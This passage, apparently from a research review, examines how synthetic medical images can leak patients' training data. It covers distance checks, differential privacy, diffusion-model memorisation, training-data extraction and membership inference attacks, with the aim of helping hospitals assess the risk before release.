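Supporters of distance checks can fairly reply that critics expect too much of these checks. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) introduces DCR to test whether synthetic data are simple copies or minor alterations of real patients' records. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes its purpose similarly. Yao and colleagues accept that the check can catch a release that consists mostly of copies. The check also correctly flagged Georgia Tech's unprotected lung model in the ImageCLEF contest.

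Distance checks are also much faster than the strongest attacks. Pathak and colleagues needed 30 to 90 minutes to compute the distances for a whole dataset. An attack with imitation generators took them 18 to 21 hours for ten records when the generator was a GAN. A publisher who refreshes a dataset every week could not run such an attack on every record.

This is a good argument for running the check, but not for treating a pass as proof of safety, as some companies have done. Ganev and De Cristofaro quote one that described data passing the tests as "truly anonymous". (Ganev worked for a competing company.) After they shared their findings with two companies, one changed its marketing and the other stopped combining filters with differential privacy. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) still warns that such metrics are easy to interpret but poor indicators of risk.

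A test based on average distance can miss the exposure of a single patient. Suppose a generator copies one patient's scan once in a release of 5,000, and the average distance to the training set would otherwise be 0.50. The copy lowers that average by 0.0001, which no test would detect, but the patient is fully exposed. Differential privacy instead guarantees a bound that applies to that scan as much as to any other, and to every release the generator could have produced, but it often reduces the quality of the data. In Ward and colleagues' benchmark, the only generator with differential privacy (ε = 1) leaked the least and produced the least useful data.

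A hospital that can't accept that loss can at least measure the risk for each record instead of the average. *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) recommends this because typical records are often safe while outliers are not. For images, that would mean attacking the most unusual scans in the training set and comparing them with equally unusual scans held out from it. This test can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, and van Breugel and colleagues explicitly warn against using DOMIAS to certify that data are private.

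## Diffusion models that reproduce CIFAR-10 training images

A diffusion model can retain detailed traces of its training images even when the images released from it pass a distance check. The traces come from the training task, since a model that performed it perfectly would generate only its training images. How close a real model comes to doing so depends mainly on its size, the number of training images and the length of training.

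### The best denoiser for a finite training set

In each training step, the developer takes a training image xᵢ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get a noisy image xₜ. The network receives xₜ and has to recover xᵢ. Its penalty is the squared distance between its answer D and xᵢ. (Most networks predict the noise instead of the clean image, which amounts to the same thing.)

Several training images could have produced the same noisy image, but the network can give only one answer. The probability density of getting xₜ from xᵢ is proportional to

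**wᵢ = exp(−‖xₜ − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)**

so the average penalty for the answer D is proportional to the sum of wᵢ‖D − xᵢ‖² over all training images. The penalty is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means that the sum of wᵢ(D − xᵢ) is zero. Solving for D gives

**D(xₜ) = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)**

A denoiser's best estimate of the clean image is an average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy image. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) derives the equivalent formula for networks that predict noise and uses it to build a membership attack.

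Suppose the training set contains just two one-pixel images, with the values −1 and 1, and the network receives the noisy value 0.4.

| Noise σ | Weight on 1 | Weight on −1 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.9997 |

At high noise, either image could easily have produced 0.4, so the best estimate is close to their midpoint, but at low noise only the image with the value 1 is a plausible source.

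A sampler generates an image by starting from strong noise and moving towards D in small steps as the noise level falls. In a simple version, halving the noise also halves the distance to the current D. A value of 0.4 at σ = 0.3 moves to 0.70, then to 0.85, and ends at 1. Every positive starting value ends at 1 and every negative one at −1. The sampler never produces 0.5, even if such values are common in the population that the two images came from. With photographs too, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image as the noise falls, and the last steps end on that image.

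### Why trained models usually generate new images

The best denoiser is hard to learn at low noise because its output changes abruptly. In the one-pixel example at σ = 0.3, the output goes from almost −1 to almost 1 as the input rises from −0.2 to 0.2. With thousands of training images, the output jumps wherever the closest training image changes. A network with too few parameters can't represent all these jumps, so it learns a smoother function that produces new images. A larger network could represent them, but neural networks tend to learn gradual changes first and abrupt ones much later.

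Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how much later. They trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA faces, which they had reduced to 32 × 32 grey pixels. At intervals, they generated 10,000 faces and counted one as a copy if its closest training face was less than a third as far away as the second-closest. For a network with 4 million parameters, the results were roughly

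**good faces appear after 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training images n**

**copies appear after 300 × n training steps**

With 1,024 training faces, copying would begin after about 307,000 steps, and with 4,096, after about 1.2 million. A developer who stops training once the faces look good but before copying begins gets new faces from a network that would have copied with more training. With fewer than about 330 training faces, copies appear before the faces look good.

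Bonnaire and colleagues used every training image at every step, so that each had the same number of exposures whatever the size of the set. Copying still began later in proportion to n, so the delay does not arise because each face comes up less often in a larger set. It arises because a larger set makes the best denoiser more irregular, and the network needs longer to fit it.

They also varied the network's size from 1 million to 16 million parameters. Doubling its width roughly halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time before it started copying training images.

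The figure of 300 steps per image is specific to this set-up, which uses plain gradient descent. Most developers use an optimiser called Adam, which needs far fewer steps. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-million-parameter network with Adam on 4,096 faces. After 20,000 steps, 0.1% of its outputs were already copies, whereas the 300-step rule, adjusted for the network's width, predicts that copying would start at about 600,000 steps.

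A hospital training on CT slices therefore has to find its own stopping point. The standard measure of image quality can't identify it, because that measure stayed flat from when the model first generated good faces until copying began. The denoising error on held-out images gives an earlier warning. In Bonnaire and colleagues' runs, this error began to rise some time before the first copies appeared, while the error on training images kept falling.

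With 32,768 faces, the two errors remained close even after 11 million steps. Bonnaire and colleagues conclude that a network lacks the capacity to copy its training images, however long training lasts, once their number exceeds a limit that depends on the network. They tested only fairly small networks, so they could not say where that limit lies for larger ones.

### A million images from sixteen models

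Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that diffusion models of high quality copy individual photographs. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, and generated 65,536 images from each, or 1,048,576 in all. No label or prompt steered these models. Among the generated images, Nasr and colleagues found copies of 1,280 different training photographs, about 2.5% of the set. (They also extracted copies from Stable Diffusion by using captions as prompts.)

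The 2.5% from this copy audit is the share of training photographs that any of 16 models reproduced at least once. A single model reproduces fewer. Nasr and colleagues also generated a million images from each of two published diffusion models, which others had trained on all of CIFAR-10, and recovered 232 photographs from one and 301 from the other.

On these numbers, an ordinary release would probably contain few copies of training photographs. If each of the 301 photographs came up once in the million images, a release of 50,000 would include about 14 copies. For an attacker who held one of the 50,000 training photographs, the chance that the release contained a copy of it would be about 1 in 3,500.

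Five published GANs each reproduced between 49 and 150 training images from the same number of samples. The best of them, StyleGAN-ADA, had the same image quality score as the diffusion model that reproduced 301, but reproduced half as many. This fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation that training a model to restore individual images encourages memorisation.

### Separating copies from blue skies

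Nasr and colleagues first looked for copies by plain pixel distance. Even with a very strict threshold, nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies or green landscapes, which are close to many training photographs at once. They therefore divided each generated image's distance to its closest training photograph by its typical distance to other close ones:

**score = distance to the closest training photograph / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 closest)**

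A score below 1 means the closest photograph is less than half as far away as the average of the 50. The closest distances in the table below are from two of Nasr and colleagues' examples, but the averages are invented to fit their description.

| Generated image | Distance to closest | Average distance to 50 closest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky, not a copy | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| Copy of a training photograph | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.7 |

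The sky image is closer to its nearest training photograph than the real copy is, so raw distance makes it look more like a copy. Dividing each distance by the image's average distance to other training photographs reverses the order. This correction serves the same purpose as the reference generator in *GAN-Leaks*, but it uses those photographs, rather than a generator, to measure how easy an image is to match.

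Duplicates in the training set can make this kind of rule fail. If the set contains two identical photographs, a generated copy is equally close to both, so Bonnaire and colleagues' comparison of the closest with the second-closest would miss it. Averaging over 50 neighbours still works with one duplicate, but not with dozens. Plain pictures can also still be mistaken for copies, as Kriplani and colleagues found with a similar correction.

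More sophisticated measures of similarity did no better. Nasr and colleagues found that neither structural similarity nor the distance between CLIP embeddings reliably identified copies of CIFAR-10 training images, even with the whole training set and a million generated images to compare. An attacker with one query image and a few thousand synthetic ones has much less data, so a CLIP search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a release contains no copies.

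This failure may not extend to larger pictures. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide and contain little of the detail that CLIP normally receives. The measures that Nasr and colleagues name also do not include a copy-detection network such as the one by Pizzi and colleagues.

### Which photographs come back

Some photographs are easier to copy than others, whatever the model. Nasr and colleagues trained a StyleGAN on half of CIFAR-10 and recovered 361 training photographs from the model. Of these, 244 were also among the 1,280 that the diffusion models had copied. If the models had copied photographs at random, the overlap would have been about 10.

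Duplication is one cause, because a photograph that appears three times in the training set gets three times the weight in the formula for the best denoiser. If the value 1 appeared three times in the one-pixel example and −1 once, a perfect model would generate 1 three-quarters of the time.

However, duplicates explain only a small part of the copying in CIFAR-10. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates and retrained, the number of copied photographs fell from 1,280 (about 2.6% of the full set) to 986 (2.2% of the smaller set). They expect deduplication to help more with Stable Diffusion, where the link between duplication and copying was much stronger.

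Isolation also makes a photograph easier to store. Verma and colleagues prove a result about this for a perfect denoiser. Suppose someone adds noise with standard deviation σ to a training image, and the only other training image is at a distance d. The probability that denoising ends on the other image is at most

**½ × exp(−d² / 8σ²)**

This is 6.8% when d is four times σ and 0.02% when d is eight times σ. The model therefore recovers an isolated image from noise that would make it confuse two similar ones. Trained models showed a similar pattern in Nasr and colleagues' membership tests, where the easiest members to detect looked very different from the rest of CIFAR-10. The hardest were all duplicates, because one copy could be in the training half while an identical one was outside it, making membership unclear.

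Hasegawa and Yasuda (2025), in *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models*, tried to measure directly how easily a model reproduces a training image. A deterministic sampler turns each noise pattern into one image, so it can also be run backwards to turn an image into noise. Hasegawa and Yasuda ran it backwards from points on a tiny sphere around a training image. If the points spread widely, a large region of noise leads to that image or something very close to it, and a random starting point is more likely to fall in that region.

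They first tried this on a model they had deliberately overfitted to 64 photographs and their mirror images. Around trained images, the sphere stretched about 380-fold on average in each of 100 directions, compared with about 42-fold around unseen ones. They then trained a model normally on all of CIFAR-10 and measured the 1,280 photographs that Nasr and colleagues had recovered. On average, these had higher growth rates than photographs that had not been copied, a difference statistically significant at the 1% level. The highest-scoring photographs tended to have simpler compositions than the lowest-scoring ones.

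A hospital could use such a measure to find scans at risk before it releases anything, since following one direction for one step was enough to separate the two groups statistically. But some photographs with high scores had never turned up as copies. Many were almost a single colour or showed a small object on a plain background, and Hasegawa and Yasuda could not explain their scores. Plain pictures may be easy for the model to produce, whether or not it trained on them. The experiment can't rule this out, because every photograph in its second part was a training image.

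Diffusion models easily copy simple photographs, but unusual training images are the easiest to detect with a membership test. Both findings can be true because a copy appears in the output only if random noise leads to it often enough, whereas a membership test starts from the photograph itself and needs only a detectable response from the model. An unusual patient's scan could therefore be absent from every release and still be the easiest to detect for someone who has the model.

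### Traces that form before the first copy

Verma and colleagues tracked this kind of hidden memorisation during training. A diffusion model gives each noisy image a direction to move in to become cleaner. They took 64 points on a small sphere around an image and measured how strongly the directions at those points led back to the image. A strong inward pull suggests that the model has stored that particular image. The one-pixel example shows this pull at low noise, where every value near 1 moves towards 1.

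They trained a model on 1,024 small grey CelebA faces with plain gradient descent and recorded when each sign of memorisation appeared.

| Training step | What changed |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | The error on held-out faces reached its minimum and began to rise |
| 65,000 | The inward pull became stronger around training faces than around held-out faces |
| 90,000 | The first copy appeared among the generated faces |
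| 155,000 | Copies exceeded 1% of generated faces |

For 25,000 steps, the model treated training faces differently from other faces, but a search of its output would have found no copies. With more training faces, both this difference and the first copies appeared later, again roughly in proportion to n.

Verma and colleagues also used the inward pull as a membership test on CelebA. Its AUC was 0.52 at step 60,000, 0.89 at step 115,000 and 1.00 at step 200,000. At step 115,000, it identified 31.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The difference that appears before the first copy is thus one between averages and is at first too small to classify single faces reliably, but the test becomes powerful while copies are still rare.

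Stored images can also be recovered by cyclic denoising, in which the investigator adds a little noise to a generated image, lets the model remove it, and repeats this hundreds of times. The image gradually drifts into a nearby stable state. Verma and colleagues applied this to a model trained on 8,192 CIFAR-10 photographs, at a point when none of its ordinary samples were copies. After 500 cycles, 3.2% of the images had become copies of training photographs. In a model trained on 4,096 faces, the share rose from 0.1% to more than 30%.

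A stable state is not always a training image. Earlier in the CIFAR-10 model's training, about half of the sequences settled on stripes, blocks of colour or other patterns that matched no single photograph. Confirming that a state is a copy requires the training set or a candidate image.

Whether an investigator finds copies also depends on how many samples they draw. Verma and colleagues generated 10,000 images at each stage of the CIFAR-10 model's training. Finding no copies among 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which would produce about 300 copies in a million images. The published diffusion model from which Nasr and colleagues recovered 301 photographs could have had about that rate. Some of the hidden memorisation might therefore have been visible in a much larger sample, though not in a release of a few thousand images. All the training runs used images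 32 pixels wide, and Verma and colleagues leave open whether the same stages occur in large models trained on web data.

### How much a search of the output misses

Researchers can use a set of published CIFAR-10 models to compare attacks with and without access to the model. *GAN-Leaks* and the Monte Carlo attack had done barely better than guessing on one diffusion model. Do and Alabi attacked the released version of that model using the same split between members and non-members, but they could feed it images of their choice.

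Their attack, DIME, starts from the formula for the best denoiser. Most earlier attacks, such as the one by Rao and colleagues, measure only how far the model's answer is from the query image. The one-pixel example shows how this can fail. If the query is 0, which is not in the training set, the average of −1 and 1 is also 0, so the answer matches the query perfectly. DIME therefore adds a second term for how widely the training images behind the answer are spread:

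**expected error = (distance from the query to the weighted average)² + spread of the training images around that average**

For the query 0, the first term is 0 and the second is 1, which correctly suggests a non-member. For the query 1 at low noise, both terms are close to 0.

The attacker can't see the training images but can estimate their spread by changing the query slightly. If the model's output is an average of widely separated images, a small change to the query shifts their weights and changes the output a lot. DIME compares the model's output for the query with its outputs for randomly altered versions, which takes as few as two requests to the model. The attacker also needs some known members and non-members of the training set to choose the noise level and the relative weight of the two terms.

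The table compares results on this CIFAR-10 model. The over-representation attack looks for regions where the generator produces unusually many images. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* tested it alongside the other two output-only attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Generated images | 50.5% |
| *GAN-Leaks* | Generated images | 50.7% |
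| Over-representation | Generated images | 53.2% |
| DIME | 2 requests to the model | 84.2% |
| DIME | 31 requests to the model | 87.3% |

With 31 requests, DIME had an AUC of 0.94 and identified 50.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. With two requests, it identified 30.9%.

The model may have copied some training images despite the low accuracy of the output-only attacks. An attacker who recognised 2.5% of members from copies and labelled every other image a non-member would be right only 51.3% of the time on a balanced test.

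Do and Alabi report that DIME identifies up to three times as many members as the best earlier attack, but this overstates its advantage. Their version of the attack by Rao and colleagues identified 16.1% of CIFAR-10 members with 30 requests, whereas Rao and colleagues had reported 44.6%. Part of the difference may come from Do and Alabi's stricter procedure, in which they chose all settings on separate data. Both figures are far higher than the output-only attacks achieved.

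DIME's success varied widely between training sets. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 98.0% of members for a model trained on 10,000 STL-10 photographs, but only 18.8% for one trained on 30,000 CelebA faces. On a larger model trained on ImageNet, it identified 15.3%. The ImageNet test took its non-members from ImageNetV2, a separate collection, so differences between the two sources may have helped DIME distinguish members from non-members.

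Nasr and colleagues found an even larger gap when the attacker could train other models for comparison. Their attack adds noise to a photograph, measures how well the target model removes it, and checks whether the error is closer to that of models trained with the photograph or without it. A moderate amount of noise works best, since any model can remove very light noise and none can recover a photograph from very heavy noise. On models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, the attack identified 71% of the training photographs at a false positive rate of 1%. A million images from similar models had revealed copies of only 2.5% of the photographs.

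The attack's success rate rose from 7% to nearly 100% as the models' image quality improved. Nasr and colleagues warn that better models may leak more, but they measured this trend over the course of training. Longer training could have independently improved the images and increased memorisation.

A publisher who withholds the model but runs a website where users can fill in missing parts of a picture still gives some of this access. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, had the model fill it in 5,000 times, and used a membership score to choose the ten best results. The chosen results were closer to the hidden half when the photograph had been in the training set. Scoring required access to the model, so someone with only the website would probably do worse.

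In a test on 1,000 CelebA faces, differential privacy with ε from 1 to 10 reduced the AUC of the DIME attack from 0.87 to between 0.51 and 0.53, which is close to random guessing. The test did not measure whether the protected model's faces were good enough to use. On CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues could not get differentially private training to work, even with ε around 50.

A hospital has its own model and can run the stronger attacks before it publishes anything. The results of these attacks will usually overstate what an outsider could learn from 5,000 images. But any information the released images carry about the training scans comes through the model, so testing with the model can find leaks that searching one release would miss.

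## Text prompts and other conditions that decide whether copies appear

A model that takes prompts may copy a training image under one prompt and never under any other. A scan can therefore be easy to recover from a hospital's generator but missing from everything the hospital publishes. Whether it appears in the release depends on which prompts the hospital used and how often.

### How a release can miss a copy

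Suppose a generator copies a training image x with probability q whenever it receives a condition c. The condition could be a caption, a class label, a segmentation mask or, in some face generators, an identity. The publisher makes N images and uses c for a share π of them. If no other condition produces copies of x, then

**expected number of copies = Nπq**

**chance of at least one copy = 1 − (1 − πq)^N**

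Take a release of a million images and a caption that produces a copy once in every 100 tries, so that q = 0.01.

| Share of images made with the caption (π) | Expected copies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the middle row, the publisher used the caption for about one image, so the chance of a copy is q. In the last row, even a billion images would contain no copy. Most hospital releases are much smaller. With 5,000 images and π = 0.001, the chance of a copy is about 5%.

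For someone who can enter prompts, the chance of getting a copy doesn't depend on π. Entering the caption 500 times gives five copies on average and a 99.3% chance of at least one. The model is the same in every case, so it may still be able to produce copies even if a release contains none.

### Extracting copies from Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues extracted photographs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by using training captions as prompts. Testing every caption was impractical, so they chose captions of images that appeared many times in the training set. They computed a CLIP embedding for each of 160 million training images, treated pairs with very similar embeddings as near-duplicates, and kept the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images. They generated 500 images from each caption, or 175 million in all.

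"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" looked for likely copies by generating 500 images from each caption and comparing them with one another. Different random noise should lead to different pictures, so a model that keeps returning the same picture has probably stored it. The paper flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 images were all nearly identical. To avoid false matches between pictures that shared only a grey background, it cut each image into 16 tiles and measured the distance between two images as the largest distance between tiles in the same position.

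This test needs no access to the training set, but it misses captions that produce copies only occasionally. If a caption produces a copy 1% of the time (q = 0.01), a batch of 500 images has only about a 3% chance of containing at least ten copies.

Nasr and colleagues then compared the flagged images with the training set and found 94 within a strict pixel distance of a training image and 13 more that looked like near-copies. They give the total as 109, although these figures add up to 107. That is about one caption in 3,300, even though they had picked the captions most likely to work. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, and 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. The prompt didn't have to match the caption exactly. In one case, a woman's name alone reproduced a photograph whose caption also contained the title of a talk.

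"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" also tested Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, and extracted 23 images using the 1,000 most-duplicated captions. The paper concludes that Imagen memorises more than Stable Diffusion, but the two extraction rates aren't comparable because the Stable Diffusion test used the top 350,000 captions. Its test on outliers, the training images least like any others, gives a better comparison. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images, all of which appeared only once in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Duplication is therefore not always necessary for copying, which matters for hospitals because most scans appear only once.

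### Copies from ordinary prompts

Few users enter the captions of heavily duplicated images. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* took 9,000 random captions from the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated one image from each, and compared the results with 12 million training images using SSCD, the copy-detection embedding by Pizzi and colleagues. About 170 images, or 1.88%, had a similarity above 0.5 to some training image, and many of these showed obvious copying.

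This rate is much higher than one caption in 3,300 because it includes partial copies, meaning pictures that reproduce one object or background from a training image, such as a sofa beneath a new painting. The rate is probably still too low, since the search covered less than 0.6% of the model's training images.

None of the 9,000 generated images matched the training image whose caption had produced it. The copies that did appear were of other training images, often with quite different captions. An attacker who prompted the model with each training image's caption and looked for a copy of that image would not have identified any of the 9,000 as members. This agrees with the extraction experiment, where even the most promising captions produced only about three copies per 9,000.

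Certain phrases seem to trigger copying. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a description produced a particular sofa from the training set about 20% of the time. In the formula, q is therefore about 0.2 for prompts containing that phrase, so a publisher could include a copy of the sofa in a release without ever using its caption.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had removed many duplicates from the training data. They then searched about 400 million training images for matches. About 1,200 generated images (1.2%) had a similarity score above 0.5. A prompt for a flower made of fire produced an image that matched a photograph of orchids.

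The true rate could be higher, because the search covered only about 40% of the training set, or lower, because SSCD wrongly matched some plain textures as copies. Either way, a publisher can't rule out copies by writing new prompts, though doing so may make copies of any particular image less likely.

### Why a rare caption can retrieve one image

Conditions hide copies from people who don't use them, but they can also cause copying. For a model without conditions, the best possible denoiser returns a weighted average of all the training images. With captions, the training penalty for a caption c depends only on the images that have that caption, so the best answer becomes

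**D(xₜ, c) = sum of wᵢxᵢ / sum of wᵢ, over the training images with caption c**

If only one image has the caption, the average is that image, so the best denoiser returns it whatever the noise, and q is 1. If 1,000 images share a label, a perfect model would still copy, but it would return each one only about once in 1,000 tries.

A unique caption also makes the image easier to learn, because the best output for that caption is constant, without the abrupt jumps that delay memorisation in an unconditional model. The network instead has to tell captions apart, which is easy when their wording differs.

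Somepalli and colleagues tested the effect of captions by training Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten classes. They kept the photographs the same and varied the text:

- every photograph had the caption "An image"
- every photograph had a caption naming its class
- every photograph had its own description, written by a captioning model called BLIP
- every photograph had its own sequence of six random words or word fragments

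Somepalli and colleagues measured copying by the SSCD similarity between each generated image and its closest training image. They used the 95th percentile so that the many original images wouldn't hide the copies. The shared caption led to the least copying and the BLIP descriptions to the most. Random sequences led to less copying than the descriptions, though they were just as distinctive. The researchers conclude that a caption works best as a key when it also relates to what the image shows.

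Copying increased when the text encoder, previously kept fixed, was also trained. This fits the idea that captions act as keys to particular training images, since a trainable encoder can push the representations of similar captions further apart.

In a separate test on 10,000 captioned web images, the copying score was 0.638 when each image had one caption, and 0.420 when each had 20 extra captions and the model saw a random one each time. Each caption can act as a cue for reproducing its image, and the model sees each cue less often when an image has many captions. Varying the captions could even outweigh the effect of duplication. When some images appeared five times as often in training, the score rose from 0.638 to 0.663 if they kept the same caption, but fell to 0.576 if the caption varied.

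Class labels are much less effective than text prompts at retrieving training images. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* also examined a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which is similar in size and design to Stable Diffusion but takes one of 1,000 class labels instead of text. The paper found no exact copies among 1,000 generated images for each of 100 classes. It lists text conditioning, uneven duplication and longer training as possible reasons why Stable Diffusion behaves differently. A hospital that conditions its generator only on "tuberculosis" or "healthy" may therefore take less risk than one that uses each patient's radiology report, although a rare diagnosis could still single out one patient.

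*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) attributes copying to specific "trigger" tokens in a prompt and tries to reduce it by changing how the model uses them. Somepalli and colleagues lowered the copying score from 0.638 to 0.524 without retraining the model, by randomly replacing or adding words in the prompt. A hospital could alter its prompts this way before generating a dataset for release. This would not protect the model itself, because anyone who had the model could enter the original caption.

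There is little evidence on newer models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes that few verified examples of memorised images and their prompts exist for SDXL, a larger successor to the early versions of Stable Diffusion. Testing its method on SDXL first required making the model memorise 51 images.

### Prompting with the query image's own caption

An attacker who can enter prompts doesn't need an exact copy to tell whether an image was in the training set. Pang and Wang prompt the model several times with the query image's caption, or with one from a captioning model if the real caption is unknown, and average the similarities between the query and the generated images. The attack needs only a few images because each is generated from the caption most likely to reproduce the query. In one test on models that imitate artists' styles, three images per query were enough.

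The attacker also has to know how similar a non-member would be to the synthetic images. Pang and Wang therefore train their own model on other captioned images and use it to learn the difference between members and non-members. Their model doesn't need to have the same design as the target. When they used a different generator, Kandinsky, the AUC on faces fell only from about 0.93 to about 0.86.

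When the attacker had the true captions but knew none of the members, the attack identified 54% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. However, the model had trained for 500 passes over only 100 faces. The test used as many non-members as members, so a 1% rate probably means that one non-member was wrongly identified as a member. With 1,000 training faces, the best version of the attack was still right more than 60% of the time.

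The attack is much harder when the attacker doesn't know the image's caption. The table shows the AUC when the attacker has only the image and captions it with a model called BLIP2. "Tuned" means that the attacker first trained BLIP2 on other captions from the same source.

| Images | Tuned captions | Untuned captions |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| WIT (Wikipedia images) | 0.83 | 0.56 |
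| COCO photographs | 0.73 | 0.65 |

For face images, the attack worked almost as well when the attacker knew only the style of the captions as when the attacker knew the captions themselves, and it nearly failed when the attacker knew neither. A general captioning model might describe a lung scan as a black and white picture of a chest, whereas the hospital's prompts might list the findings in a fixed order. An attacker who had seen a few of the hospital's prompts could imitate them.

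Machine-written captions can also work better than the original ones. *VidLeaks* (2026), which attacks models that generate video from text, reports an AUC of 0.89 with the original captions, 0.93 with captions by Google's Gemini Pro and 0.98 with captions by another model, Doubao. Even after the attackers deleted 30% of the words from Gemini's captions, the AUC was 0.90. The paper attributes the gap to the original captions, which were often short or vague. A detailed description may be closer to what the model has associated with the video than the few words it trained on.

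### Starting from the query image

Some services accept an image as well as a prompt. *GenAI Confessions* (Bohacek and Farid, 2025) uses this to start generation near the query image. The attack needs an image-to-image service with an adjustable strength. At strength 0 the model returns the input image unchanged, and at strength 1 the output depends only on the prompt.

The attacker enters the query image with its caption at six strengths from 0.02 to 1, generates ten images at each, and records the smallest distance between the query and any of the ten, measured with the perceptual metric DreamSim. A simple classifier then uses the six distances to predict whether the model trained on the query image. If it did, its outputs should stay closer to the query as the strength rises than they otherwise would.

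Bohacek and Farid photographed pairs of similar street scenes in the San Francisco area and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one photograph from each of 100 pairs. Their classifier for detecting training images was 85% accurate and identified 74% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. They also tested it on 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to have memorised, and its accuracy was 93%, with a true positive rate of 90%.

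The tests on street scenes had about 40 non-members each and the test on memorised images had 74, too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%. The 74 were pictures that another generator, DALL-E 2, had made from the members' captions. Those captions cause Stable Diffusion to reproduce the memorised photographs, so at high strength its output was bound to be close to the members and far from the DALL-E 2 pictures. The difference would probably be smaller with real non-members, which have their own captions.

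The picture input may also have contributed less than it seems. The gap between members and non-members in the street scenes was 2.1 standard deviations at strength 0.8, and it was still 2.1 at strength 1, where the model ignores the picture. The caption alone therefore separated the two groups just as well. When Bohacek and Farid gave the members new captions with different wording, the gap at strength 1 shrank to 1.5, which is still large. (They tried the method on ten images in the commercial generator Midjourney and saw a similar pattern, but could not produce a verdict for each image because its strength scale is different.)

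Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, put information about the query image into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. This works because of a flaw in how developers usually train these models. Even at the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion's training, the input contains the original image at about 7% of its full strength, so the model learns to use faint traces of an image in what should be pure noise.

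The attacker takes the public model from which the target was built and runs it backwards, turning the query image into a noise pattern that retains some of its content. The attacker then gives this noise and the caption to the target and measures the pixel distance between its output and the query. On COCO photographs, this kind of noise brought the output much closer to members than random noise did, with the average distance falling from 0.40 to 0.25. For non-members, it rose from 0.50 to 0.54. (These distances come from running the target itself backwards, which a real attacker could not do.)

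Lian and colleagues compared their attack with Pang and Wang's on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that they had fine-tuned on 500 to 2,500 images. Each table cell gives the AUC with the true captions, then with captions from BLIP.

| Training images | Pang and Wang | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from text-to-image-2M | 0.84 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.71 |
| 2,500 from COCO | 0.73 → 0.53 | 0.90 → 0.64 |
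| 1,000 from Flickr | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.76 → 0.58 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack by Lian and colleagues identified 21.8% of the COCO members with the true captions and 5.6% with BLIP's captions. Controlling the noise therefore helps a great deal, but the attack still works much better with the true caption. The attack also requires users to be able to set the starting noise, which a widely used programming library allows, so a website that chooses its own noise would block it. An attacker who doesn't know which public model the target came from can use a different public model, and even one with a substantially different architecture gave an AUC of 0.77.

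### Small private sets and web-scale training

These high AUCs all come from models trained further on a small set or from images already known to be memorised. Qi and colleagues argue that such tests overstate the risk to images in a model's original training set, because each of those images makes up a far smaller share of the training data. A recent study with much more access to the model supports their argument.

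Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, assume an attacker who can give the model a noisy version of the query image and read its prediction of the noise. They ask whether another caption would improve that prediction. If r is the error in the prediction with the true caption, and δ is the change in the prediction when the attacker switches to another caption, the score is

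**v = (r · δ) / ‖δ‖**

A negative v means that a small step towards the other caption's prediction would reduce the error. For a member, training has already fitted the prediction to the true caption, so such a step reduces the error less and v tends to be higher. The attacker averages v over several captions and noise levels.

The table compares this attack with two others. CLiD uses the same access to measure how much lower the error is with the true caption than with a shortened or empty one. The reworded-caption attack by Qi and colleagues needs only generated images.

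| Attack | AUC, Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained further on 2,500 COCO images | AUC, original training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| CLiD | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.57 |

On the original training data, even the best attack identified only 10% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. Qi and colleagues had reported a higher AUC for their method, about 0.66. Oddly, the method did worst on the model that memorised the most, and Cha and colleagues may not have reproduced it under the conditions that suit it.

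The COCO column is more relevant to hospitals, because few have enough scans to train a large generator from scratch. Many will instead fine-tune a public model on a few hundred or a few thousand scans. A newer public model is not necessarily safer. When Cha and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on the same 2,500 photographs, their attack had an AUC of 0.97 and identified 63% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

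### Segmentation masks as conditions

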